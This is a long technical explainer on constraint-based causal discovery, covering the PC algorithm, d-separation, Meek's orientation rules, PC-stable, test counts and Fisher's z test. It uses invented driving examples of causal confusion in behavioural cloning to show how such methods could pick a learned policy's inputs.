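# Causal discovery from conditional independence tests on one dataset, and its use for choosing the inputs of learned policies

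## Causal graphs, conditional independence and misleading policy inputs

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data which variables cause which. Constraint-based methods, one of its oldest families, need only passively recorded data. They test which variables are statistically independent of each other once the values of certain other variables are known, and keep the diagrams of cause and effect that fit the results. The standard constraint-based method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Biologists use such methods to look for genes that regulate other genes. The same tests might also pick out which observations a machine should act on when it learns to act by copying people.

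A driving example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows why one would need to choose a policy's inputs. Two neural networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Model A receives a camera image showing the windscreen and the dashboard. Model B has the same architecture and receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both finish training with a low error, but on the road model B drives well and model A does not. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake when the light is on.

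Each network is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. It is trained by behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning. At each moment *t*, the recording holds an observation *X<sup>t</sup>* and the expert's action *A<sup>t</sup>*, and the network learns to predict *A<sup>t</sup>* from *X<sup>t</sup>*. Some parts of the observation, such as a pedestrian in the road, cause the expert's action. Others, such as the brake light, merely correlate with it and are called nuisance variables. Causal confusion is the failure of a cloned policy that acts on nuisance variables instead of the causes of the expert's actions. The body of the paper mostly uses the term "causal misidentification".

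Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of video frames, and a driver who brakes in one frame is still braking in the next with probability 0.9. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A policy that copies the light predicts 98% of the recorded actions correctly. Its errors all occur in frames where braking starts or stops, and braking starts in only about one in ninety of the frames with the light off. If this policy drives the car, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

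### Why a good prediction can make a bad driver

In ordinary supervised learning, a nuisance variable does little harm because its correlations in the training data also hold in the test data. This condition fails when a policy is in use, because its actions determine what it observes next and the data it encounters drift away from the expert's. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. The policy has learned that the previous action nearly always predicts the present one, so after braking once by mistake, it continues to brake because it has just braked.

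The damage can grow faster than the length of the drive. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step, the known worst-case bound on its extra loss over *T* steps is *T*²ε, because one mistake leads to situations the expert rarely showed, where further mistakes are more likely. Asking the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches can reduce this to order *T*ε. If ε is 0.001 and *T* is 1,000, the first bound allows an error at every step, while the second allows about one error in the whole run.

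More information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several control tasks and video games. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when it played. They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions had a better validation perplexity than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269). It also averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), but collisions varied so much between runs that this difference alone is weak evidence.

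A nuisance variable need not be an effect of the action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that takes a book from a shelf. It should pull the book horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with the horizontal pull. The trained policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, causing the upper book to fall, and its success rate was 44%. The rate rose to 84% after the researchers traced the failures to the demonstrations and rebalanced the data. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, list further cases, including driving policies that take the car's speed as an input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Each case has so far required either its own fix or querying the expert,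 which is burdensome, and they call these problems as a whole "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

Researchers disagree about whether the problem is causal. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous observation and action as a confounder, a common cause of the present observation and the present action. Spencer and colleagues answer that the recording contains that common cause. If the recording includes everything relevant, and the data are unlimited and cover every situation, behavioural cloning recovers the expert's rule. They attribute the policy's failure to too little data or to a class of policies too narrow to contain the expert's. This seems right but incomplete for the invented example. The frames where braking starts show that the pedestrian matters and the light does not, and a long enough recording would contain plenty of them. A real recording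 contains few, and a network without the light as an input has to learn from those few.

Both sides agree that in a harder case, where the expert acts on information missing from the recording, more data may not help. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that cloning can match the expert when there are no unobserved confounders, but can fall short when such confounders exist and the imitator's inputs differ from the expert's. In either case, someone has to choose the policy's inputs.

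### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables reachable from it along the arrows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together produce the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. The flame's parents, or direct causes, are the gas level and the igniter. The knob is not a parent, because it acts on the flame only through the gas level. If the gas level were left out of the graph, an arrow would run from the knob to the flame, so whether a cause counts as direct depends on the choice of variables.

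An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match produces a flame regardless of the state of the knob and the igniter. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into the flame and leaves all others in place. The flame still cooks the meat but does not change the position of the knob. Judea Pearl writes an intervention that sets *X* to *x* as do(*X* = *x*).

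Setting a variable and seeing it can give very different answers. In the invented recording, the driver brakes in 90% of the frames where the light is on. Now let a mechanic wire the light to a switch and turn it on at random moments. The driver takes no notice of the light, so the share of lit frames with braking falls to 10%, the overall rate:

P(brake | light on) = 0.9, but P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.1.

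A pedestrian placed in the road would pass the same test, because the driver does respond to pedestrians. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy keeps working when its data change only if it relies solely on the true causes of the expert's action. An experimenter could find those causes by changing the inputs and observing how the expert responds. Anyone who has only a recording must instead look for statistical patterns that the causal graph leaves in the data.

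### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent given *Z* if *X* gives no further information about *Y* once *Z* is known. This means that P(*x*, *y* | *z*) = P(*x* | *z*) · P(*y* | *z*) for all values with P(*z*) > 0. *Z* may be one variable, several or none, and a set that makes two variables conditionally independent is called a separating set for them.

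Three variables joined by two arrows can form three patterns. If we ignore time for now, each pattern has an example in which the driver's braking is the middle variable.

| Pattern | Example | Outer two variables | Outer two, given braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | pedestrian → braking → brake light | dependent | independent |
| Fork | brake light ← braking → car slows | dependent | independent |
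| Collider | pedestrian → braking ← flat tyre | independent | dependent |

In the chain, a pedestrian makes a lit brake light more likely only by making the driver more likely to brake. Once we know whether the driver is braking, knowing about the pedestrian doesn't help predict the light. In the fork, the light and the car's slowing are correlated because braking causes both, and they become independent once we know whether the driver is braking.

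Conditioning on a collider, a variable into which two arrows of a path point, has the opposite effect and can make independent variables dependent. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 10% of cases, a tyre independently goes flat in 10% of cases, and the driver brakes exactly when at least one of these happens. The driver then brakes in 19% of cases, and among those the chance of a pedestrian is 10/19, or about 53%. If the tyres are sound, that chance rises to 100%. If a tyre is flat, it falls back to 10%, because the flat tyre already accounts for the braking. This is called "explaining away". Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) adds that conditioning on an effect of the collider does the same, so seeing only the brake light would also make the pedestrian and the tyre dependent.

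Larger graphs consist of these patterns strung together, and one rule, called d-separation, covers them all. A path between two variables is any run of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, give the condition. Given a set *Z* of known variables, a path is open if

- every collider on it is in *Z* or has a descendant in *Z*, and
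- every other variable on it is outside *Z*.

Otherwise *Z* blocks the path. If *Z* blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. Geiger and colleagues state that d-separated variables are independent given *Z* in every probability distribution that fits the graph, and that if *Z* does not d-separate two variables, they are dependent given *Z* in at least one such distribution. So the arrows alone determine all the independences that a graph implies.

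Applied to the cloned driver, the rule gives an encouraging answer. Put time back in and suppose the true graph is this:

brake light now ← braking before ← pedestrian before → pedestrian now → braking now

The only path from the light to the present braking contains no collider, so it is open and the two correlate. This correlation misled model A. Conditioning on the pedestrian's current presence blocks the path, so the light then carries no information about whether the driver will brake. No set of variables separates the pedestrian from the braking, because an arrow joins them directly. An analyst with only the recording could in principle detect both facts, remove the light from the inputs and keep the pedestrian.

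### Graphs that no independence test can tell apart

The chain and the fork have the same entries in the table, so conditional independence tests cannot distinguish them. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) explains why. A causal graph splits the joint probability of its variables into a product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the chain *a* → *b* → *c*, the product is P(*a*) P(*b* | *a*) P(*c* | *b*). By Bayes' rule, P(*a*) P(*b* | *a*) equals P(*b*) P(*a* | *b*), so the product becomes P(*b*) P(*a* | *b*) P(*c* | *b*), which is the product for the fork *a* ← *b* → *c*. Applying Bayes' rule again gives the reversed chain *a* ← *b* ← *c*. Any data that one of these three graphs can produce, the other two can produce as well. The collider's product, P(*a*) P(*c*) P(*b* | *a*, *c*), cannot be rewritten in this way to match the others.

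All causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences form an equivalence class. Verma and Pearl prove that two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same skeleton (the graph without its arrowheads) and the same set of colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Independence tests can find the class, but they can't distinguish the graphs within it.

This matters for a policy. If the recorded variables are pedestrian, braking and brake light, with no information about time, the equivalence class of the true chain pedestrian → braking → brake light also contains pedestrian ← braking ← brake light. In this second graph the light causes the braking, which is model A's mistake, and the independences in the recording do not rule it out.

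Adding one more variable can determine the direction of every arrow. Here that variable is the flat tyre, a second cause of braking that is unrelated to the pedestrian. Pedestrian and tyre are independent but become dependent given braking, so both arrows must point into braking. If the light also pointed into braking, pedestrian and light would form a collider there and would be independent. In the recording, however, they are dependent, and they become independent given braking. The arrow therefore runs from braking to light, and the equivalence class contains only one graph.

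A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable helps to predict it. In the same graph, the Markov blanket of braking includes the brake light.

### What the inference takes for granted

Inferring the arrows of a causal graph from conditional independences relies on three assumptions, which *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) states formally. One of the paper's examples can illustrate all three. Countries that eat more chocolate per head also win more Nobel prizes per head, presumably because wealthier countries spend more on both chocolate and research.

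Under the causal Markov condition, every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents in the causal graph. If wealth is the only common cause of a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes, and neither affects the other, then chocolate consumption should not help predict prizes among equally wealthy countries.

Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, is the assumption that the data contain no conditional independences except those the causal graph implies. So if wealth drives chocolate consumption, the two must be statistically dependent.

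Causal sufficiency means that every common cause of two measured variables is itself measured. The table of countries needs a column for wealth.

Recorded decisions have an advantage over the table of countries because they come in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem of Pearl's for such data. It assumes that only earlier variables can cause later ones, that every combination of values has some probability of occurring, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the Markov condition and a weaker relative of faithfulness hold. The probabilities then determine a single causal graph rather than a class of graphs. In a driving record the observation comes before the action, so any arrow between them must point to the action, and the analyst only needs to find out whether the arrow exists. De Haan and colleagues nevertheless ruled out the PC algorithm for finding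 which observations cause an expert's action, after a check on the benchmark task MountainCar in which even the true causes looked like nuisance variables.

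## The PC algorithm step by step

When the time order of the variables is known, the analyst needs only one test per pair to decide whether to draw an arrow. The analyst draws it if the later variable still depends on the earlier one given everything else that came before the later one. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, derive this procedure from a 1983 definition by Wermuth and Lauritzen and grant that "in a sense" it solves the problem. But the order is often unknown, and the tests condition on almost everything at once. With 37 variables that take three values each, testing two variables given the other 35 means comparing frequencies across 3<sup>35</sup>, or about 50 quadrillion, combinations of values. Even a very large sample contains only a fraction of them.

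The SGS algorithm, named after Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, works without a time order. Yu, Li and Liu (2016), in *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, count it among the earliest constraint-based algorithms. SGS joins every pair of variables with an edge, then removes the edge between two variables if some set of the others separates them. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, this gives the right skeleton, because two variables share an arrow exactly when no set of other variables separates them. The search is slow because SGS has to try every possible set before it can keep an edge. With *p* variables, that means 2<sup>*p*−2</sup> tests per arrow.

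PC reaches the same result with fewer tests. According to the *PC* chapter of the manual for Tetrad, a software package for causal discovery, the algorithm dates to a 1991 paper by Spirtes and Glymour and is still the baseline for comparisons with new algorithms.

### Why PC conditions only on neighbours

PC relies on the fact that if two variables in a causal graph have no arrow between them, the parents of one of them form a separating set. Because a causal graph has no cycles, at least one of two such variables *X* and *Y*, say *Y*, is not a descendant of the other. By the Markov condition, the parents of *X* then separate *X* from *Y*.

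Anyone who knew the parents would already know the graph, as Maathuis and Nandy (2015) point out in *A review of some recent advances in causal inference*, but PC only has to include the parents in its search, without knowing which variables they are. Two variables are neighbours if they still share an edge in the current graph. PC deletes an edge only after it has found a separating set, and no set separates a variable from its parent, so the parents of *X* always remain among its neighbours. A search through all sets of neighbours will therefore include the set of parents, and it can leave out variables that have lost their edges to both *X* and *Y*.

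### The four steps

Suppose for now that every test gives the right answer. The version of PC in *Order-Independent Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2014) then runs as follows.

1. Join every pair of variables with an edge that has no arrowhead.
2. Remove edges, beginning with conditioning sets of size zero. For each pair that still shares an edge, test whether the two are independent given a set of the current size, drawn from the neighbours of one or the other. If they are, delete the edge and record the set. After all pairs have had their turn, increase the size by one and repeat. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours left to make up a set of the required size. The remaining edges are the skeleton.
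3. Find the colliders. Go through every triple *X* – *Z* – *Y* in which *X* and *Y* share no edge. If the separating set recorded for *X* and *Y* does not contain *Z*, draw *X* → *Z* ← *Y*.
4. Add an arrowhead to any remaining edge that can point in only one direction, and repeat until no such edge is left.

PC can identify colliders because, by d-separation, every set that separates *X* and *Y* excludes *Z* if *Z* is a collider and includes it otherwise. With perfect tests, it therefore doesn't matter which separating set PC recorded.

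The last step uses the three Meek rules, which Christopher Meek gives in *Causal Inference and Causal Explanation with Background Knowledge* (2013, first published in 1995). Each rule excludes one direction of an edge because that direction would create either a cycle or a collider that PC would already have found.

- If *X* → *Z* – *Y*, and *X* and *Y* share no edge, draw *Z* → *Y*. The opposite arrow would make *Z* a collider.
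- If *X* → *Z* → *Y*, and *X* and *Y* share an edge, draw *X* → *Y*. The opposite arrow would complete a cycle.
- If *X* – *Y*, *X* – *Z* → *Y* and *X* – *W* → *Y*, and *Z* and *W* share no edge, draw *X* → *Y*.

To justify the third rule, suppose the arrow ran from *Y* to *X*. Since *Z* → *Y* → *X*, the edge between *Z* and *X* would have to point to *X* to avoid a cycle, and so would the edge between *W* and *X*. *Z* and *W* would then collide at *X* without sharing an edge, and PC would have drawn that collider in the previous step.

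Meek proved that these rules find exactly the arrows that all graphs in the equivalence class share. Any edge left without an arrowhead therefore points one way in some of these graphs and the other way in others. A fourth rule is needed only if the analyst supplies arrows known from other sources, such as the order of events. Meek's procedure adds these one at a time, applies the rules after each, and stops with a failure if a supplied arrow contradicts one that the data have already determined.

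### A driver with two reasons to brake

Consider four variables from an invented driving record: whether a pedestrian is in the road, whether the traffic signal is red, whether the driver brakes, and whether the brake light is on. The true graph is

pedestrian → braking ← red signal, with braking → brake light.

A pedestrian is present in 10% of cases, and the signal is independently red in 20%. The driver brakes with probability 95% if there is a pedestrian, a red signal or both, and with probability 5% otherwise. The brake light is on in 98% of cases with braking and 2% of cases without.

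The example works only if the light is unreliable. If the light always matched the braking, knowing the light would reveal the braking, so the pedestrian and the braking would be independent given the light. This would violate faithfulness, because an arrow joins the pedestrian and the braking.

If PC takes the variables in the order listed, it runs 17 tests.

| Size of conditioning set | Tests | Edges removed | Separating set |
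|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | pedestrian – red signal | empty |
| 1 | 8 | pedestrian – brake light; red signal – brake light | braking, for both |
| 2 | 3 | none | – |

In the first round, PC tests all six pairs without conditioning on anything. Only the pedestrian and the red signal are independent. The pedestrian and the brake light, for example, are strongly dependent, since the brake light is on in 93% of cases with a pedestrian and 24% of cases without.

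In the second round, PC conditions on one neighbour at a time. The brake light is on in 98% of cases where the driver brakes and 2% of cases where the driver does not, whether or not there is a pedestrian. PC therefore removes the edge between pedestrian and brake light and records braking as the separating set. It removes the edge between red signal and brake light for the same reason.

Braking now has three neighbours and the other variables have one each. The third round tests each of the three remaining edges given braking's other two neighbours. All three pairs are still dependent, so the edges stay. The search stops here because a fourth round would need a variable with at least four neighbours. The final skeleton has three edges, which all meet at braking.

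PC next looks for colliders. The pedestrian and the red signal share no edge, and their separating set is empty. Because that set doesn't contain braking, PC draws pedestrian → braking ← red signal. The separating sets for the pedestrian and the brake light, and for the red signal and the brake light, both contain braking, so braking is not a collider between either pair.

The edge between braking and the brake light still has no arrowhead. Meek's first rule orients it as braking → brake light, because the graph already contains pedestrian → braking and the pedestrian and the brake light share no edge. Every edge now points in the right direction, and PC has identified the brake light as an effect of braking without any information about time or about how cars work.

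PC saves nothing over SGS here, because braking is a neighbour of every other variable. It saves tests when the record also contains irrelevant variables. Suppose we add 16 of them, such as the radio station and the outside temperature, all independent of one another and of the original four. PC removes all their edges in the first round, which takes 190 tests, and then runs the same 11 tests as before, for a total of 201. SGS has to test each of the three true edges given every subset of the other 18 variables, which takes 3 × 2<sup>18</sup> = 786,432 tests.

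### The same driver without the red signal

Now delete the red signal from the record. All three remaining pairs are dependent. Given braking, the pedestrian and the brake light become independent, so PC removes their edge and is left with

pedestrian – braking – brake light.

The separating set contains braking, so braking is not a collider. Meek's rules all need an existing arrow, and there is none, so PC stops. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives this unoriented chain as the correct output for the whole equivalence class. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the chain whether a policy should act on the pedestrian or on the brake light.

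The strength of the dependences does not help either. In this example, the brake light is the stronger predictor of braking, but it is the wrong variable to choose. The driver brakes in 95% of cases with a pedestrian and 23% of cases without one, compared with 95% of cases with the light on and less than 1% with it off.

A single fact from outside the data can orient some or all of the undirected edges. If the analyst knows that pedestrians cause drivers to brake, Meek's first rule gives braking → brake light, and the whole graph is determined. If the analyst knows only that braking turns on the light, the edge between pedestrian and braking can still point either way. According to its manual, Tetrad's implementation of PC accepts required and forbidden arrows, as well as a division of the variables into earlier and later ones.

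A second cause of braking does not always help PC orient the edges. The pedestrian and the signal were independent in the four-variable example, but in a real city pedestrians tend to step out when the signal is red for cars. An arrow then runs from the signal to the pedestrian, and no set of variables separates the two. PC therefore keeps the edge between them and can no longer use them to identify braking as a collider. The skeleton is now a triangle of pedestrian, signal and braking, with the brake light attached to braking, and none of its four edges receives an arrowhead. Even though the record contains all the relevant variables and every test is correct, PC cannot rule out that the brake light causes braking.

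### Proofs of correctness

If the data are faithful to a causal graph without hidden common causes, and every test result is correct, PC returns the equivalence class of that graph. Spirtes and colleagues prove this in their book for both SGS and PC. They also assume that every unit in the population has the same causal relations. In a driving record, for example, all the drivers must respond to the same things. They call these conditions "a strong set of assumptions that is often not met in practice", but argue that most causal readings of statistical models in medicine and the social sciences need assumptions just as strong.

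With a finite sample, PC answers each question about independence with a statistical test at significance level α. Because it runs many tests, α is not the probability that the whole graph contains an error. Colombo and Maathuis treat α as a tuning parameter. Smaller values tend to produce graphs with fewer edges.

Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, prove that PC can still find the right class when there are far more variables than records. Their proof covers variables with a joint normal distribution. For these, two variables are conditionally independent exactly when their partial correlation is zero, which is the correlation left after accounting for the linear influence of the conditioning variables. The proof also requires the following as the number of records *n* grows:

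- The number of variables grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- No variable has more than about *n*<sup>1−*b*</sup> neighbours, for some *b* between 0 and 1 (1 included).
- Partial correlations that are not zero stay above a limit that shrinks no faster than *n*<sup>−*d*</sup>, with *d* smaller than *b*/2. They also stay a fixed distance away from 1 and −1.

The probability of any error in the output then falls to zero at the rate exp(−*Cn*<sup>1−2*d*</sup>), where *C* is a positive constant. So the number of variables can be very large if the graph is sparse, meaning that each variable has few neighbours.

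The limit on weak correlations is the most demanding condition. The proof needs a limit of this kind because a real dependence can be arbitrarily weak. Earlier results that Kalisch and Bühlmann cite show that, under faithfulness alone, no single sample size is therefore large enough for all graphs and distributions. The limit also affects the choice of α, because the value used in the proof depends on the smallest non-zero partial correlation, which the analyst does not know.

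Maathuis and Nandy report that a version with rank correlations extends the result to a wider class of continuous distributions. Neither result covers a driving record, because braking is a yes-or-no variable and the proofs assume independent observations. A driver who brakes in one video frame is probably still braking in the next.

### When the order of the columns changes the graph

If every test is correct, the order in which PC takes the variables does not affect its output. Spirtes and colleagues noticed in their book that with real tests, the consequences of a wrong answer can depend on when it occurs. If PC mistakenly deletes an edge early on, it also drops a variable from a list of neighbours, and may then never try the separating set that would have removed some other edge.

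Colombo and Maathuis work through an example with five variables. An arrow joins every pair except *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, which are independent, and *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>4</sub>, which are independent given *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub>. One test wrongly finds that *X*<sub>3</sub> and *X*<sub>4</sub> are independent given *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>5</sub>.

If PC tests the pair *X*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>4</sub> first, it conditions on *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub> and correctly removes the edge. It then removes the edge between *X*<sub>3</sub> and *X*<sub>4</sub> by mistake, so the skeleton contains one error. If PC tests *X*<sub>3</sub>, *X*<sub>4</sub> first, it still removes their edge by mistake, and *X*<sub>3</sub> is then no longer a neighbour of *X*<sub>4</sub>. PC therefore never tests *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>4</sub> given *X*<sub>1</sub> and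 *X*<sub>3</sub>, so their edge stays in the graph as a second error.

Their repair, PC-stable, stores every variable's list of neighbours at the start of each round and uses these lists until the round ends, so deletions take effect only in the next round. In the five-variable case, both orders then produce the skeleton with one error. PC-stable usually runs more tests than PC and is slightly slower, but the tests within a round can run in parallel. Maathuis and Nandy note that it has become the default in pcalg, a widely used R package.

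The problem can be severe when there are many variables and few records. Colombo and Maathuis used measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary yeast cultures and ran PC with the genes in 25 random orders. Each run found roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 of these appeared in every run, another 1,500 in at least half of the runs, and about 2,000 in no more than half. PC-stable found 2,086 edges, which roughly matched those that were stable across the runs.

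The yeast study had also measured the genes in 234 strains that each lacked one gene, so PC's results could be checked against experiments. An earlier analysis had used PC to rank pairs of genes by the estimated size of the causal effect, and its ranking agreed with the experiments significantly better than chance (p < 0.001). When Colombo and Maathuis repeated the analysis with the genes in other orders, some rankings did much better than the published one and others did no better than random guessing. The order of the genes in the data file is arbitrary, so the published success was partly luck.

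A stable result can still be wrong, as the missing edge in the five-variable case shows. But simulations suggest that PC-stable is also more accurate than PC. Colombo and Maathuis generated 250 random graphs with 1,000 variables and drew 50 records from each. PC-stable's skeletons contained fewer errors than PC's at every value of α they tried. With few variables, the two performed about equally well.

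PC-stable removes order dependence only from the skeleton. The arrowheads can still depend on the order, because a test error may add a false separating set, and PC looks only at the first set it found. Colombo and Maathuis therefore collect all the separating sets among the neighbours of the two outer variables of each triple. A conservative version draws a collider only if the middle variable is in none of these sets, and leaves the triple undecided if it is in some but not all. They found that this version often decided very few triples, so they proposed a majority rule, which draws a collider if the middle variable is in fewer than half of the sets.

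Arrowheads are less reliable than the skeleton. Kalisch and Bühlmann explain that whether an edge belongs in the skeleton depends on a small part of the graph, while its direction can depend on conclusions about distant parts. In the braking example, the direction of the edge from braking to the brake light depends entirely on a test of two other variables, the pedestrian and the red signal. If that test wrongly finds a dependence, the edge loses its arrowhead.

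### How many tests the search needs

Conditioning only on neighbours makes PC fast on sparse graphs, but not on graphs where some variable has many neighbours. Spirtes and colleagues give an upper limit. If no variable has more than *k* neighbours in the true graph, PC runs at most

*p*(*p* − 1) · [C(*p* − 1, 0) + C(*p* − 1, 1) + … + C(*p* − 1, *k*)]

tests, where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items out of *m*. With 100 variables, the limit is about 1.6 billion for *k* = 3 and about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> for *k* = 10. Spirtes and colleagues call the limit loose and say that the average number of tests is much smaller. In practice, they could recover sparse graphs with as many as a hundred variables. For larger problems they suggest limiting the size of the conditioning sets, which saves tests but may leave extra edges in the graph.

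However, the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours. Suppose a driver's braking has 20 independent causes. For each of the 20 edges, PC has to condition on every subset of the other 19 causes before keeping the edge. This takes 20 × 2<sup>19</sup> tests, more than ten million, for a graph with only 21 variables.

*On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) shows that another algorithm can avoid most of these tests. The number of tests it needs depends on the correct output of PC, and specifically on *s*, the number of variables in the largest group where every two share an edge without an arrowhead.

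In the example with 20 independent causes, every edge has an arrowhead, so *s* is 1. In the chain pedestrian – braking – brake light, *s* is 2. In the city where pedestrians step out on red, the pedestrian, the signal and the braking form a triangle of edges without arrowheads, so *s* is 3. At most, *s* is one more than the largest number of neighbours any variable has, and it is often much smaller. Franquesa Monés and colleagues draw a graph with *p* variables in which one variable has *p* − 2 neighbours but *s* is only 2.

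Their algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search (GAS), needs at most *p*<sup>O(*s*)</sup> tests, meaning *p* raised to some fixed multiple of *s*. The best limit for earlier algorithms had the largest number of neighbours in the exponent instead of *s*. GAS saves tests by identifying which variables come earlier in the causal order while it is still removing edges. If two variables are independent but become dependent given a third, the third must be a collider or a descendant of one, so GAS puts it after the other two. In the 20-cause example, this places braking after its causes. When GAS tests later variables, it conditions on the entire set of earlier ones it has found. This gives it part of the advantage of a known time order, with which each pair needs only one test.

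The paper also proves that no algorithm relying only on conditional independence tests can do much better. Any such algorithm needs at least 2<sup>*s*</sup> − *s* − 1 tests to confirm the right equivalence class. The minimum is 4 for the pedestrian, signal and braking triangle, and 1,048,555 for *s* = 20.

The proof starts from the group of *s* variables that defines *s*. Let *W* be any subset of the group that leaves out at least two members. Suppose an algorithm has run no test whose conditioning set contains the members of *W* and no other members of the group. The edges in the group have no fixed direction, so its members can stand in any causal order. Some graph in the class therefore has one member *u* first, then the members of *W*, then another member *v*. Deleting the arrow from *u* to *v* produces a graph in a different equivalence class that gives the same result on every test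 the algorithm has run. To rule out such graphs, the algorithm needs at least one test for each of the 2<sup>*s*</sup> − *s* − 1 possible choices of *W*.

The two limits nearly match. Since *p*<sup>*s*</sup> = 2<sup>*s* · log<sub>2</sub> *p*</sup>, their exponents differ only by a factor of order log *p*. Both limits apply only to the number of tests, not to how hard each one is. GAS may condition on a large set of earlier variables, whereas Spirtes and colleagues designed PC to avoid large conditioning sets because they make tests unreliable.

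In the paper's experiments on random graphs with 50 variables, GAS was much faster than PC. It was more accurate on dense graphs but less accurate on sparse ones, where PC did well. On simulated data for 100 genes, some of which had many neighbours, PC was too slow to run.

Franquesa Monés and colleagues also compared PC and GAS on real measurements of the noise from an aircraft wing. The data have six variables, so there are 240 possible tests. PC ran 104 of them and GAS ran 46. Both correctly identified the sound pressure as an effect of other variables. The experimenters had set the wing's angle themselves, so nothing else in the data could have caused it. PC got this right, but GAS classified the angle as an effect of other variables because the sound frequency and the width of the wing were independent on their own and dependent given the angle. These test results may have been correct,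 since a hidden common cause can produce the same pattern.

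## Testing conditional independence with finite data

PC's guarantees hold only if its tests give the right answers, and tests on real data sometimes do not.

A test starts from the null hypothesis that *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*. It computes a statistic that tends to be small if this hypothesis is true, and rejects the hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is a rejection when the variables are independent given *Z*, and a miss is a failure to reject when they are dependent. The significance level α, often 5%, sets the rate of false alarms but doesn't limit the rate of misses. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real dependence, and it grows with the strength of the dependence and the number of records.

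PC deletes the edge between two variables when a test fails to reject their conditional independence. It treats this failure as proof of independence, although in most of statistics it means only that the data are inconclusive.

### Fisher's z

The most common test for continuous variables is Fisher's z. According to Averin and colleagues, all seven software packages in their survey include it, and it is the default in most analyses of continuous data. It takes the partial correlation *r* measured in the sample and computes

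z = √(*n* − *m* − 3) · ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)],

where *n* is the number of records and *m* the number of conditioning variables. If the variables have a joint normal distribution and the true partial correlation is zero, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects independence if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose the true partial correlation of two variables given a third is 0.1, and the sample partial correlation is also 0.1. With 200 records, z is √196 × 0.1003, or about 1.4, so the test does not reject independence and PC wrongly deletes the edge. With 1,000 records, z is about 3.2 and PC keeps the edge. In practice, z varies across samples around these values with a standard deviation of about 1, so the test misses the dependence in about 71% of samples with 200 records and 11% of samples with 1,000.

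PC removes an edge as soon as one test fails to reject independence, so it keeps a true edge only if every test it runs on that edge rejects. In the earlier example with a pedestrian, a red signal, braking and a brake light, PC ran four tests on each of the three true edges. If each test had a power of 95% and the tests were independent, PC would keep all three edges with a probability of 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 54%. Tests on the same records are not independent, so this figure is a rough guide.

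The usual corrections for running many tests make each test more likely to miss a real dependence. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests at an overall level of 5%, the threshold for z rises from 1.96 to about 4.06, and the test would miss the partial correlation of 0.1 in about 81% of samples with 1,000 records. Averin and colleagues report that most implementations of PC make no correction. For analysts who want one, they suggest methods that limit the expected share of false edges among those found. These methods don't limit the share of true edges that are missed.

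Fisher's z is very fast. Once the software has computed the correlations between all the variables, the time per test depends only on the number of conditioning variables. But the test can fail if the relationships are not linear or the variables are not normal. For example, a driver may brake when the car drifts towards either side of the lane. If drifts to the left and right are equally common, the correlation between the car's position and braking is zero, and PC deletes the edge between them no matter how many records there are.

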